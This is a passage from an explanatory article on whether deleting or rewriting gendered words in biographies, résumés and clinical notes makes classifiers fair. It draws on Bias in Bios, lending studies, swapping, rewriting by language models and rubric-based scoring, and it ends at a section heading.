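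The true positive rates are therefore equal. A classifier takes only the text as input, so the share of female surgeons it labels correctly is the total probability, among female surgeons, of all the texts it labels "surgeon". The share of male surgeons is the total probability of the same texts among male surgeons. Under the condition, each text has the same probability in both groups, so the totals are equal. This holds for any classifier, however it was trained.

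The comparison has to be within each occupation. If most nurses are women and nurses write about patients, scrubbed biographies will still contain information about gender, but that alone creates no gap in true positive rates. Hiding gender across the whole population is not enough to prevent a gap. The aptitude test described earlier gave no information about gender, yet it identified a smaller share of qualified women than of qualified men.

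The condition can also be tested by training a probe to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies of equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. If the probe is right more than half the time on new biographies, the condition is false.

### The founding test

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most common occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The classifier predicted each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence.

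The researchers trained three kinds of classifier, each once on complete biographies and once on scrubbed ones. The *bag-of-words* classifier records only which words occur in the text. The second uses the average of the words' embeddings, and the third is a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order and gives each one an attention weight. Scrubbing deleted the person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

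Before scrubbing, all three classifiers relied on these words. In the swap test, the researchers removed first names and replaced the remaining gender indicators with those of the other gender, which changed between 4.6 and 12.2 per cent of predictions. Some of the changes followed gender stereotypes. The bag-of-words classifier recognised some female rappers only when their biographies used male words. When the biographies used female words, it mistook 14.7 per cent of these rappers for models. It also recognised some male paralegals only when their biographies used female words, and mistook 7.1 per cent of them for attorneys when the biographies used male words.

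| Classifier | Predictions changed by swap | Correlation before scrubbing | Correlation after scrubbing | Gender predicted from scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 65.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 | – |
| Recurrent network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 68.2% |

The share of women in an occupation had a strong positive correlation with the gap in true positive rates (women's rate minus men's). The classifiers therefore tended to recognise women less often than men in occupations with few women, and men less often than women in occupations with few men. Scrubbing gendered words narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly the same, but some gaps remained large and the pattern persisted.

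The last column shows that the condition for scrubbing to work was not met. To measure this, the researchers trained new classifiers to predict gender from 42,000 scrubbed biographies, 1,000 of women and 1,000 of men in each of 21 occupations. Guessing would therefore be right 50 per cent of the time, even with the occupation known.

A correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, since halving every gap would leave it unchanged. In the later experiment by Prost and colleagues on the same biographies, scrubbing cut the average gap by about a quarter.

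#### Surgeons and the feedback loop

A classifier that recognises fewer women in an occupation with few women makes the imbalance worse. In the test data, women were 14.6 per cent of surgeons. With gendered words still in the text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5 per cent of the female surgeons and 71 per cent of the male ones. Women's share of the surgeons it recognised was therefore

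(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

or 11.6 per cent. A recruiter who used this classifier to find surgeons would see a group with even fewer women than the profession has.

De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this process repeating, with the people the classifier recognises in one round becoming the candidates for the next. They used the recurrent network and let the gap depend on women's current share of the occupation. Even with the surgeons' rates held fixed, women's share would fall to about 9 per cent after two rounds and 1 per cent after ten. The simulation illustrates the direction of change and isn't a forecast, because real occupations also gain members who never passed through the classifier.

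#### What the network used instead

The attention weights suggest how the occupation classifier made up for the missing words. The researchers first found that "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" most influenced a network's predictions of gender from scrubbed text. They then compared the attention weights of these words in two occupation classifiers. The classifier trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more weight in every occupation than the one trained on complete text. The shift was similar for the other words, though smaller for "husband".

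The model seems to be replacing a missing indicator with a proxy. But attention shows only roughly what a model relies on, and the classifier also gave weight to "women" in occupations with little or no gap. The word can be relevant to the job too, as in the biography of a doctor who specialises in women's health.

### Testing whether the deleted words carry the gender information

"Husband" and "mother" nearly state a person's gender, so a defender of scrubbing might argue that the list of deleted words was too short. To make a more neutral version of the same collection of biographies, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, used a dictionary of gendered words and replaced every first name on a long list with "Sam". They then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict gender from the biographies. It was 99 per cent accurate on the original text and still 90 per cent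 accurate on the neutral version.

The 90 per cent accuracy is not directly comparable with the earlier 68.2 per cent, because Jourdan and colleagues did not balance women and men within occupations and RoBERTa had many more biographies to learn from. Occupation alone predicts gender correctly 62 per cent of the time in these data, but it can explain only part of the 90 per cent, so the stronger model probably found clues that the earlier classifiers missed.

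Many of these clues may be too weak for anyone to notice. Suppose a word appears in 60 per cent of women's biographies and 40 per cent of men's. A guess based on that word alone is right 60 per cent of the time. With 11 such words, each independent of the others, a majority vote is right 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 words it is right 98 per cent. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) makes the same point about lending data, where several features can each fall below a threshold for proxies and together still reveal the group. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

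How much gender information remains depends on the kind of text. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) examined 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical training programme. They replaced names with placeholders and changed male words to female ones, including less obvious words such as "fraternity". Their models, all older ones, then predicted gender with up to 68 per cent accuracy, slightly worse than always answering "man", since 69 per cent of the letters were for men. The macro F1 score, a fairer measure because it gives women and men equal weight, was only about 57 per cent. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" still pointed towards women, but the letters revealed much less about gender than the biographies did.

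Résumés written by language models may reveal more about gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender was still easy to recover from German résumés generated by language models, even after the researchers anonymised them and made the grammar gender-neutral. Ethnicity was much harder to recover. The most useful clues to gender were a small set of ordinary words, including "Fachkraft" (skilled worker), "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented). These clues reflect how the models describe women and men, and real applicants might choose different words. But applicants increasingly use such models to write their résumés, which could bring the same clues into real hiring data.

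Current models can also infer gender from hobbies and activities. In the Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, every model tested on this task reached an F1 score above 0.9.

### Proxy or qualification?

If "gender information" means anything that predicts gender, the second premise is true by definition, since a model without that information can't rely on gender. But the first premise is then false, because the deleted words are only part of that information. If the phrase means only names, pronouns and titles, the first premise is true, but the second is false because a model can use proxies. The argument seems to work only when the phrase changes meaning between the two premises.

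A defender could try to repair the argument by proposing to delete proxies as well. But many words correlate with gender because they describe work that more men or more women do. In a hypothetical set of biographies, 20 of 100 surgeons and 80 of 100 nurses are women. The word "husband" appears in 20 per cent of women's biographies and 5 per cent of men's, whatever their job, while "operating" appears in 60 per cent of surgeons' biographies and 10 per cent of nurses', whatever their gender.

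| Group | People | Mention "husband" | Mention "operating" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Male surgeons | 80 | 4 | 48 |
| Female nurses | 80 | 16 | 8 |
| Male nurses | 20 | 1 | 2 |

"Husband" and "operating" both help a classifier tell surgeons from nurses. Of the 25 people who mention a husband, 17 are nurses, and of the 70 who mention operating, 60 are surgeons. But "husband" is useful only as a clue to gender, because surgeons and nurses of the same gender mention it equally often. A classifier that uses it will lower the "surgeon" score of one in five female surgeons but only one in 20 male surgeons. "Operating" distinguishes surgeons from nurses within each gender, and it raises the score of 60 per cent of surgeons of either gender.

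A developer who deleted the words most correlated with gender would start with the wrong word, "operating". It appears in 50 of the 100 men's biographies and 20 of the 100 women's, a difference of 30 points, while the difference for "husband" is only 15.

It is therefore better to check whether a word still predicts the label among women alone and among men alone. This check can also fail, because some words are informative about the job and still produce a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that women and men may have different specialisations within an occupation. If female surgeons operate on children more often than male surgeons do, and nurses also write about children, then "children" will predict "nurse" within each gender. The classifier will then miss more female surgeons, even though the word isn't standing in for gender.

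The check also depends on the label. If past assessors favoured applicants who wrote "captured", the word will predict hiring among both women and men, even if it has nothing to do with the job. Under American law, the connection to the job matters. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the employer's motive. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same difference in results would have been lawful. A developer who wants to treat a correlated word as a qualification needs similar evidence that it matters to the job.

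A system can treat women fairly as a group and still favour masculine wording. *Are You Man Enough?*, a 2021 workshop paper, uses the same biographies and scores how feminine the language of each one is by training a classifier to predict whether it uses "she" or "he". Among women in occupations with more men, those with more masculine language tended to get higher scores for their true occupation. One common remedy adjusts the results after training until the gap between women and men disappears. It does not remove this pattern, because it doesn't change the order of people within a group. Some of the "masculine" language may describe specialisations rather than gender, although the classifier's word weights correlated at 0.76 with people's ratings of how gendered 600 words were.

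#### Information that a model may not use

A model can also infer group membership from text without using it in its decisions. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this for ethnicity by giving nine open models 620 invented Australian résumés. The résumés differed only in a passage on activities and interests, which contained clues to one of five backgrounds. The models identified the intended background 76 per cent of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were most obvious, and right 9 to 69 per cent of the time when the clues were faintest. But when they scored the résumés for a job, the differences in score that the models shared were less than 0.13 points out of 100.

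This is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. Most of the models recommended every candidate for the shortlist, so there was little room for a difference to appear, and Chen and Xiao say their scoring tests could not distinguish small effects from noise. The study also did not test gender. In the Singapore study, men's advantage appeared in a count of top scores, which can reveal small differences that an average hides.

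The design of a test can also create an apparent bias. When Chen and Xiao had models choose between two résumés without allowing ties, the models mostly chose whichever came first. One comparison with Anglo candidates gave a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but the difference disappeared when the models could declare a tie. A developer who checks scrubbed résumés in pairs should allow ties and test both orders.

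*Now You See Me Now You Don't* cites an argument that general-purpose language models can't satisfy unawareness, partly because they can infer group membership from their inputs. A company can delete gender from a spreadsheet and know which columns remain, but it can't list everything a language model might infer from a page of text.

### Equal treatment and equal results

Suppose a developer did manage to stop a model from relying on gender. Women could still get worse results for at least three reasons.

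#### Biased labels

The condition that makes scrubbing sufficient refers to a person's true occupation or suitability, but models learn from recorded labels. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are suitable for a job. Past assessors rated all 50 suitable men as suitable, but only 30 of the 50 suitable women. A model trained on these ratings selects 80 per cent of the people they rated suitable, which is 24 women and 40 men. It selects only four of the 20 suitable women they overlooked.

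The true positive rate gap is zero when calculated from the recorded ratings. However, scrubbing gendered words can't restore information that the assessors never recorded, and the model recognises 28 of the 50 women who are truly suitable, compared with 40 of the 50 men, a gap of 24 percentage points.

The same problem arises in criminal justice. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) notes that courts want to predict whether someone will reoffend, but the data show only who was caught. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, fairness tests based on those records may mislead. The occupation labels in Bias in Bios mostly avoid this problem because they come from the biographies' own first sentences. For the same reason, the biographies can't show how well scrubbing works when past employers were biased, which is the usual worry in hiring.

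#### Features that mean different things

A feature may also predict the outcome better for one group than for another, or indicate a different level of risk in each. COMPAS, the reoffending score, has the second problem because it overstates women's risk. Women with a score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five, and Corbett-Davies and Goel found this two-point difference across the whole range. A judge who treats equal scores equally is therefore stricter with women than their risk justifies. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men, and in 2016 the state's Supreme Court approved this because it makes the scores more accurate.

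Corbett-Davies and Goel draw a general rule from such cases. A developer can safely leave gender out if it adds nothing to a prediction once the model has the other features. Otherwise, leaving it out will generally create disparities that differences in risk don't justify.

#### The evidence from lending

Economists and other researchers have developed this argument furthest for loans. Suppose that, among applicants with the same financial record, 8 per cent of women and 12 per cent of men default, and half of the applicants are women. A lender that doesn't know their gender will predict a 10 per cent default rate for all of them. Women then pay too much for their risk and men too little, even though the lender treats applicants with the same record the same way.

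Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found this pattern at a large American online lender. They examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019, all of which a system had approved and priced without receiving race or gender. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to each group should be about equally profitable. But the annual return was 9.1 per cent on loans to women and 8.3 per cent on loans to men, which suggests that women paid more relative to their risk.

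The researchers considered two other explanations. The lender might have wanted a higher return from riskier borrowers, but men were the riskier group, so this should have made loans to men more profitable. Men might also have shopped around more and accepted only good offers, but the difference remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted their first offer.

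Because the lender withheld its risk scores, Coots and colleagues trained a stand-in model on the same features. It predicted men's risk accurately and slightly overestimated women's. Adding estimates of gender and race corrected the error. Under the new model, the approval rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 0.5 points for men. Men's interest rates would rise by 0.3 points, and women's would hardly change. The usual measure of accuracy rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who checked only this measure would probably not have noticed the problem.

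Unawareness had the opposite effect for race. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, who therefore got relatively cheap loans. Adding race would have cut their approval rate by 3 points and raised their interest rates by 0.8 points. Withholding an attribute can help one disadvantaged group and harm another, and a lender can't tell which group it helps without measuring the effect. Gender had to be guessed from first names, and race from surnames and addresses, because American lenders are not allowed to collect this information for such loans. Using it to set prices would also be illegal.

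Other work reaches a similar conclusion about gender. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon simulated lending under laws that let lenders collect and use gender, laws that let them collect it but not use it as an input, and laws that forbid collecting it. Ovchinnikov (2022) summarizes the research in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* and says that collecting such data may reduce discrimination and raise profits.

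The lending argument is less convincing for hiring. Repayment is a fairly objective outcome, while hiring labels often record somebody's opinion. Suppose past assessors accepted 50 per cent of men but only 40 per cent of equally good women with similar résumés. A model that receives gender can learn the whole 10-point difference. If scrubbing removed every clue to gender, the model would accept about 45 per cent of each group. So although adding gender corrects a model trained on accurate labels, it can teach a model to discriminate if the labels are wrong.

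In MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), the law professor Andrew Selbst warns that allowing race and gender as inputs would let bad actors discriminate in ways that are hard to police. He also worries that this approach would fail to account for nonbinary and trans people.

### What scrubbing does achieve

Scrubbing is still a useful precaution, even though it can't guarantee fairness. It narrowed the gaps in Bias in Bios with little loss of accuracy. De-Arteaga and colleagues present their result as a case in which removing a sensitive attribute improved fairness, contrary to other examples in the literature.

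Scrubbing also prevents the most direct form of discrimination, in which a model relies on the person's name or a gendered word itself. Newer models still do this. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that language models recognised occupations in Bias in Bios more reliably when the person's first name matched the gender stereotype for the job.

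A developer who deletes gendered words also doesn't need to know in advance which gender the model favours. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) cites tests in which commercial models consistently ranked women's résumés higher, and suggests that later stages of training may have overcorrected an older bias. A correction designed to help women would make such a model more biased, whereas deleting names and pronouns removes their effect in either direction.

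De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing gendered words to hiding musicians behind a curtain at orchestra auditions. Blind auditions substantially improved the gender balance of orchestras, but the sound of shoes could still reveal a player's gender, so many orchestras kept the curtain and also put down a carpet or asked players to take off their shoes.

For text, the comparison implies that gendered words must be removed during use as well as training. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave unscrubbed biographies to the network trained on scrubbed ones, its attention weight on "she" was higher than that of the network trained with the word present. Its word embeddings already placed "she" close to words it had learned to use, such as "women". A company that scrubs its training data but then feeds the model complete résumés could therefore bring back the reliance on gendered words that it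 meant to remove.

A developer who removes gendered words from the text should still keep gender labels in a separate file, where the law allows it, to measure whether gender gaps have narrowed.

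## Ways of editing gender out of text, and what each achieves

Besides scrubbing, a developer can edit gender out of text by replacing gendered words with neutral ones, adding copies with the genders swapped, deleting the words that correlate most strongly with gender, having a language model rewrite the text, or keeping only the facts that matter for the job. The table applies each technique to an invented biography: "Laura Finch is a surgeon in Leeds. She operates on children, chairs her hospital's women's network and lives with her husband."

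| Technique | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Scrubbing | Finch is a surgeon in Leeds. operates on children, chairs hospital's women's network and lives with husband. |
| Neutral replacement | Sam Finch is a surgeon in Leeds. They operate on children, chair their hospital's women's network and live with their spouse. |
| Swapping | The original, plus a copy: Liam Finch is a surgeon in Leeds. He operates on children, chairs his hospital's men's network and lives with his wife. |
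| Deletion guided by word statistics | Finch is a surgeon in Leeds. operates on, chairs hospital's network and lives with. |
| Rewriting by a language model | Laura Finch is a Leeds surgeon with expertise in paediatric surgery. She also chairs her hospital's women's network. |
| Job-relevant criteria | Qualified surgeon: yes. Specialty: paediatric surgery. Leadership experience: yes. |

Replacing gendered words with neutral ones leaves "women's network" in the text because the phrase has no neutral equivalent. Finch's work with children, which may be both a clue to gender and a fact about the job, remains in every version but one.

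### Neutral replacement

Classifiers that only count words still work when pronouns are missing, but newer language models also use sentence structure. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced gendered words in Bias in Bios instead of deleting them. They gave everyone the first name Camille and made all pronouns and titles female in one version of the data and male in another. The choice of version made no significant difference.

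After this edit, the models labelled more women as surgeons. Whether that counts as less bias depends on the measure. Suppose the data contain 80 female surgeons, and a classifier labels 50 women as surgeons and is right about 40. After the edit, it labels 70 women as surgeons and is right about 50. The share of female surgeons it labels correctly, called the *true positive rate*, rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. But the share of women labelled as surgeons who are surgeons falls from 80 to 71 per cent. In the study, the gender gap in true positive rates for surgeons narrowed, while the gap in the second measure, called *predictive parity*, widened. For physicians, the true positive rate was already higher for women than for men, and the edit widened that gap.

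In *Bias Aware AI*, a student report from the University at Buffalo, Saran and George tested a more thorough replacement on biographies and obituaries. They changed titles to "Mx.", pronouns to "they", names to "This person", and gendered nouns such as "actress" to neutral ones such as "performer". They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the edited texts. All figures in the table are percentages.

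| Texts | About men | Accuracy, word counts | Accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Wikipedia biographies | 83 | 86.5 | 88.2 |
| Longer Wikipedia biographies | 70 | 92.7 | 87.7 |
| *New York Times* obituaries | 82 | 89.2 | 96.4 |

Always answering "man" would be right 83 per cent of the time on the short biographies, so the classifiers detected only a little gender information in them. They detected much more in the longer texts.

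Some replacement words became clues to gender themselves. The word-counting classifier learned to treat "performer", which had replaced "actress", as a sign of a woman. Other clues came from what people had done, so deleting them would remove facts about their lives. For example, "air" pointed to men, largely because "air force" accounted for 42 per cent of the word's uses in men's obituaries and 5 per cent in women's.

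Neutral pronouns can also make a sentence ambiguous. Bartl and Leavy (2024) give an example about a fireman called Zachary, whose parents had an unhappy relationship. Once "he" becomes "they", a reader can't tell whether Zachary or his parents are "opposed to commitments".

### Replacing only some pronouns

Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, edited pronouns in 379,000 abstracts of medical papers from 1965 to 1980. They changed a pronoun to "they" only if it referred to someone identified by occupation, such as a surgeon. They kept the pronouns of patients and trial participants because some conditions, such as prostate and ovarian cancer, depend on sex, and removing that information could damage a model's medical reasoning.

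A language model identified the person each pronoun referred to, with about 99 per cent accuracy on a sample the researchers had labelled by hand. A second step sorted those people into patients, named individuals, occupations and other categories. The edit changed only 1,400 abstracts, or 0.4 per cent of the total.

Schaefer and Roberts then trained BERT further on the edited abstracts and, separately, on the originals. They tested both models on 50 later sentences about physicians, surgeons, doctors, practitioners and nurses, each with a missing pronoun. The model trained on the edited abstracts chose a neutral pronoun 70 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the originals 4 per cent. BERT without this further training chose one 40 per cent of the time, so the original abstracts had made it more likely to assume a gender.

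This small edit probably had a large effect because the test used exactly the kind of pronoun that the edit had changed. The model learned to write "they" after the name of a profession, but this does not show that it would treat female doctors more fairly. The researchers have not yet tested the model on clinical tasks.

The model predicted a neutral pronoun in all ten sentences about surgeons but in only three of the ten about nurses. Schaefer and Roberts connect this to how often each word occurred in the training data, where "nurse" was the rarest of the five occupations. But "practitioner" was almost as rare and got a neutral pronoun in six of its ten sentences. BERT may have kept an older association between nurses and "she", although with ten sentences per occupation the difference could also be due to chance.

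### Swapping to balance the data

Swapping, or *counterfactual data augmentation*, keeps every text and adds a copy with the genders reversed. The data then contains as many female surgeons as male ones, so a model can't learn that "she" makes "surgeon" less likely. The swap must account for grammar, because "her" becomes "his" in "her patients" but "him" in "they thanked her". It can also produce false statements, such as a man recovering from a hysterectomy.

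Swapping gendered words does not change what the other words predict about occupation. Suppose a dataset contains biographies of 20 female surgeons, ten of which mention children, and 80 male surgeons, eight of which do. Adding a swapped copy of each biography gives 100 with female words and 100 with male words, and 18 in each set mention children. Mentioning children no longer predicts gender in the training data, but it is still five times as common in the biographies of real female surgeons as in those of real male surgeons. A model that treats it as a sign of a nurse will therefore still miss more female surgeons than male ones, as it would after scrubbing.

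In Wang and colleagues' hate-speech experiments, too, swapping group words made the model's output depend less on the stated race but widened the gaps in its error rates.

### Deletion guided by word statistics

Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, began by deleting 20 hand-picked words from about 1,300 patient records. They then trained BERT to predict the patient's gender and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. After one pass through the training data, BERT scored 0.94 on the original records and −0.06 on the edited ones. After ten passes, it scored 0.88 on the edited records because it had learned to use other clues.

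The researchers then used statistics to choose the words. They ranked all words by frequency, once in notes about women and once in notes about men, and compared the two ranks. With the setting they used, each word's score is proportional to

|1/∛*r*₁ − 1/∛*r*₂|^(3/4)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the word's ranks in the two sets of notes. Suppose "husband" ranks 200th in women's notes and 3,000th in men's, while "pain" ranks 50th and 55th. "Husband" gets 0.18 and "pain" gets 0.03. The researchers deleted words from the top of the list until the deleted words accounted for a chosen share of the total score.

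In intensive-care notes from a database of 46,520 patients, deleting the top 268 words, 10 per cent of the total, cut the score for predicting gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Deleting more words made little further difference until almost 80 per cent of the total were gone, when the score fell to about zero.

To measure how the deletions affected the clinical task, they trained classifiers to recognise the ten most common conditions from the same notes. For six of the ten, performance did not fall noticeably until the deleted words made up about 80 per cent of the total. With the heaviest deletion in their main comparison, most conditions lost between 5 and 40 per cent of their original score, but urinary tract infection lost all of it. This may be because the infection presents differently in women and men, but the classifier was also poor at recognising it before any words were deleted,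 scoring only 0.23.

Deleting the first 268 words therefore removed most of the detectable gender information and did little harm. Heavier deletion shortened many notes drastically, and the words most strongly linked to gender included medical terms such as "hysterectomy" and "parathyroid". In biographies, deletion would probably do harm sooner, because words about the work itself, such as "operating", can be among the most strongly gendered.

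### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can rewrite a whole sentence, but it may add stereotypes of its own. In *GenWriter*, Soundararajan and Delany (2025) tried to prevent this by having the model fill in templates made from sentences that people had written. They had GPT-4o turn each sentence in 500 biographies of nurses and surgeons into a template, with gaps for details such as the person's name, job and university. To rewrite a sentence about a woman, their system found the most similar template from a man's biography, and GPT-4o filled the gaps with her details. For a sentence about a man, the system used a template from a woman's biography. They kept names and pronouns in the text because they aimed to remove subtler differences in how people describe women and men.

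They rewrote another 300 biographies, trained BERT to tell nurses from surgeons, and tested it on 9,764 biographies that the system had not rewritten. The table gives the true positive rate gaps in percentage points. In all three versions, the model recognised female nurses more often than male ones, and male surgeons more often than female ones.

| Training biographies | Accuracy | Gap for nurses | Gap for surgeons |
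|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.55% | 9 | 8 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o alone | 85.11% | 5 | 7 |
| Rewritten by GenWriter | 89.15% | 1 | 3 |

GenWriter reduced the gap by 89 per cent for nurses and 62 per cent for surgeons, the only two occupations studied. Accuracy fell by less than half a point. The training set contained equal numbers of women and men in each job, so "she" could not predict "nurse" in that data. The original gaps must therefore have come from other wording or from BERT's earlier training.

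The 89 per cent reduction is calculated from rounded figures of 9 and 1, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 82 to 95 per cent. The test set also included only 502 male nurses, so each gap has a margin of error of about 3 points. The improvement for nurses is too large to be due to chance in the test set, but training on a different 300 biographies might have given a different result.

GPT-4o on its own tended to add words such as "dedicated" and "skilled", which appear in published lists of gendered language. GenWriter avoided this but left some details incomplete. One surgeon's biography mentioned her average patient rating but omitted the number, and a nurse's had an added reference to undergraduate studies at an unnamed university. Such errors may do little harm in a classifier's training data, but an applicant would not want them in a biography that an employer reads.

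### Specifying what a model may use

All these edits try to remove gender and keep everything else. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, instead list what a model may use and discard the rest. They worked with the admissions staff of a master's programme in public policy to write 396 criteria on topics such as coursework, grades, work experience and letters of recommendation. Language models from the GPT-5 series scored every application on each criterion. These scores form the *rubric embedding*, from which a linear model learned to predict admissions scores.

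The researchers tested whether this would protect a model from biased labels. They took 1,112 real applications, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. Then they created biased scores by raising men's and lowering women's by *b* points on average, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the biased scores and looked at which applicants each model ranked in the top 20 per cent.

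For comparison, they trained other models on ordinary text embeddings of the full applications and of redacted versions with names, pronouns and similar words made neutral. The table shows how well a classifier could predict gender from each, measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that the classifier correctly identifies the man when given a randomly chosen man and woman, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

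| What the model receives | AUC for gender |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of full applications | 99.6% |
| Embeddings of redacted applications | 81.3% |
| Rubric scores | 61.7% |

Gender information matters here because it lets a model reproduce the bias in the labels. Isley and colleagues proved that, for bias of this kind, the average advantage of a male version of an application over a female version is

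advantage = advantage with true labels + 2*b* × *s*

where *s* is how much the swap changes the probability, judging from the embedding, that the applicant is a man. For embeddings of the full applications, they estimated *s* at 0.91 and the first term at −0.64. If *b* is 1, the male version therefore gains −0.64 + 2 × 0.91, or 1.18 points. When *b* reached 2.5, the model put almost no women in the top 20 per cent.

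The −0.64 means that a model trained on the true scores slightly favoured the female versions. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some qualities that admissions officers valued and that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a stand-in for them. They point out that similar missing information could also explain why Amazon's tool penalised the word "women's", a penalty most people attribute to past biased hiring.

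Models trained on rubric scores showed almost no bias in the swap test. At every level of *b*, the group they selected was also more gender-balanced and had higher true scores than the group selected under any alternative, including redaction and removing gender from the embeddings.

However, the test favoured the rubric. Admissions staff at the same programme supplied both the criteria and the scores treated as correct, so the rubric probably contained most of what mattered. The injected bias also depended only on gender, whereas real assessors might undervalue things that women do more often. If past assessors underrated paediatric surgeons, a model would learn to give Laura Finch's specialty too little weight, even though specialty is a legitimate criterion. Isley and colleagues simulated a similar bias by adding a bonus for graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom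 were men. The rubric model still passed the swap test, but it selected weaker groups as the bonus grew.

The study covers one master's programme and no employers. A rubric also takes a lot of experts' time, and somebody has to decide whether chairing a women's network counts as leadership.

### Languages and people that the edits do not fit

French, like German, marks gender in many job titles. Laura Finch would be a "chirurgienne" (surgeon) and, if married, "mariée", so neutral pronouns would not hide her gender. French writers can avoid the problem for groups by using collective nouns such as "le personnel infirmier" (the nursing staff), which has the same grammatical gender whoever belongs to it, but these nouns help little in a biography of one person.

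Edits that swap "he" and "she" leave out people who are neither men nor women. A biography that already uses "they" has no opposite version, so swapping does nothing about any bias against its subject. Giving everyone the pronoun "they" stops a model from singling such people out by pronoun, but without a separate record of gender, a developer can no longer measure how the model treats them. "They" may also not be neutral to a model. Saran and George found that LLaMA-2, an older language model, sometimes treated "they" as a sign that a person was a man. Both their study and GenWriter included only women and men, so neither provides evidence about anyone else.

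### Fine-tuning data and pretraining data

A company that edits its own data usually uses it to train an existing model further (*fine-tuning*), but that model has already learned from a huge amount of unedited text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked bias through more than 780 saved versions of language models, using pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it. In a model with a billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, and later training changed the overall level very little.

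Editing the fine-tuning data may therefore come too late. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) removed stereotyped sentences from a dataset and balanced the groups with a form of swapping that accounts for grammar and context. They then fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the edited data, but the models did not consistently do better on bias tests.

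Görge and colleagues also criticise how other researchers measure success. Fine-tuning on any data can change a model's bias score, so the fair comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on the unedited data. Suppose a model prefers the stereotype in 62 per cent of pairs before fine-tuning, 57 per cent after fine-tuning on the unedited data and 56 per cent after fine-tuning on the edited data. The edit accounts for only one point of the six-point improvement.

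Sometimes the fine-tuning data do not seem to be the main source of the bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* tested OLMo 3, an open language model, by having it write stories about invented people. When the prompt did not give a gender, the model made the characters women more often than in American employment figures, except in heavily male occupations. Its fine-tuning data had only a 7.7 per cent surplus of female words, too small to explain the size of the effects.

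There is little evidence on editing the pretraining data instead, because every test requires training a model from scratch. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) reduced the computing needed by using small models trained on about 100 million words. Each run took about 30 hours of graphics processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

One experiment added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the training text 59 per cent longer. The model learned more slowly at first but ended up almost as capable as the original, and it was clearly less biased. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the improvement came mainly from the swapping. Randomly changing references to gender and race throughout the text worked even better. Deleting toxic sentences also reduced bias, but having a language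 model rewrite them more cleanly had surprisingly little effect, perhaps because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases.

Swapping directly breaks the associations between gender and work in a text. Yahia and colleagues instead compared 25 mixtures of pretraining data with different sources and quality filters, and found broadly similar patterns of bias. Most large collections of text probably contain similar associations between gender and work, which may explain this result. Leaving out text from Reddit did, however, bring the gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests.

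Trhlik and colleagues measured preferences between sentences, not decisions about people, and their models are far smaller than those companies use today. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, which researchers would then have to confirm on large ones.

### Checking an edit

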